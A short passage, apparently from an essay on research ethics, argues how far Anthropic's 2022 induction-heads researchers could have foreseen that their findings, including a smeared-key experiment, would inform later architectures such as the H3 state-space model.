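The third conclusion is that Anthropic's researchers should have foreseen in 2022 how others would use their work. They could have foreseen the general possibility, because Olsson and colleagues had proposed an explanation for one of the most valuable abilities of large language models and had improved small transformers with smeared keys. They could also have known that other researchers were looking for alternatives to attention, since S4 had appeared four months before their paper.

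The specific use was much harder to predict. In March 2022, state-space models were best known for long signals and images, and recall tests had existed for years without changing language models. A careful reviewer would most likely have worried about the smeared-key experiment, the only one that looked like a recipe for a better model. But H3's developers clearly drew on the paper's main claim. Removing the experiment would have left that claim in place, and withholding the claim would have meant not publishing the paper.
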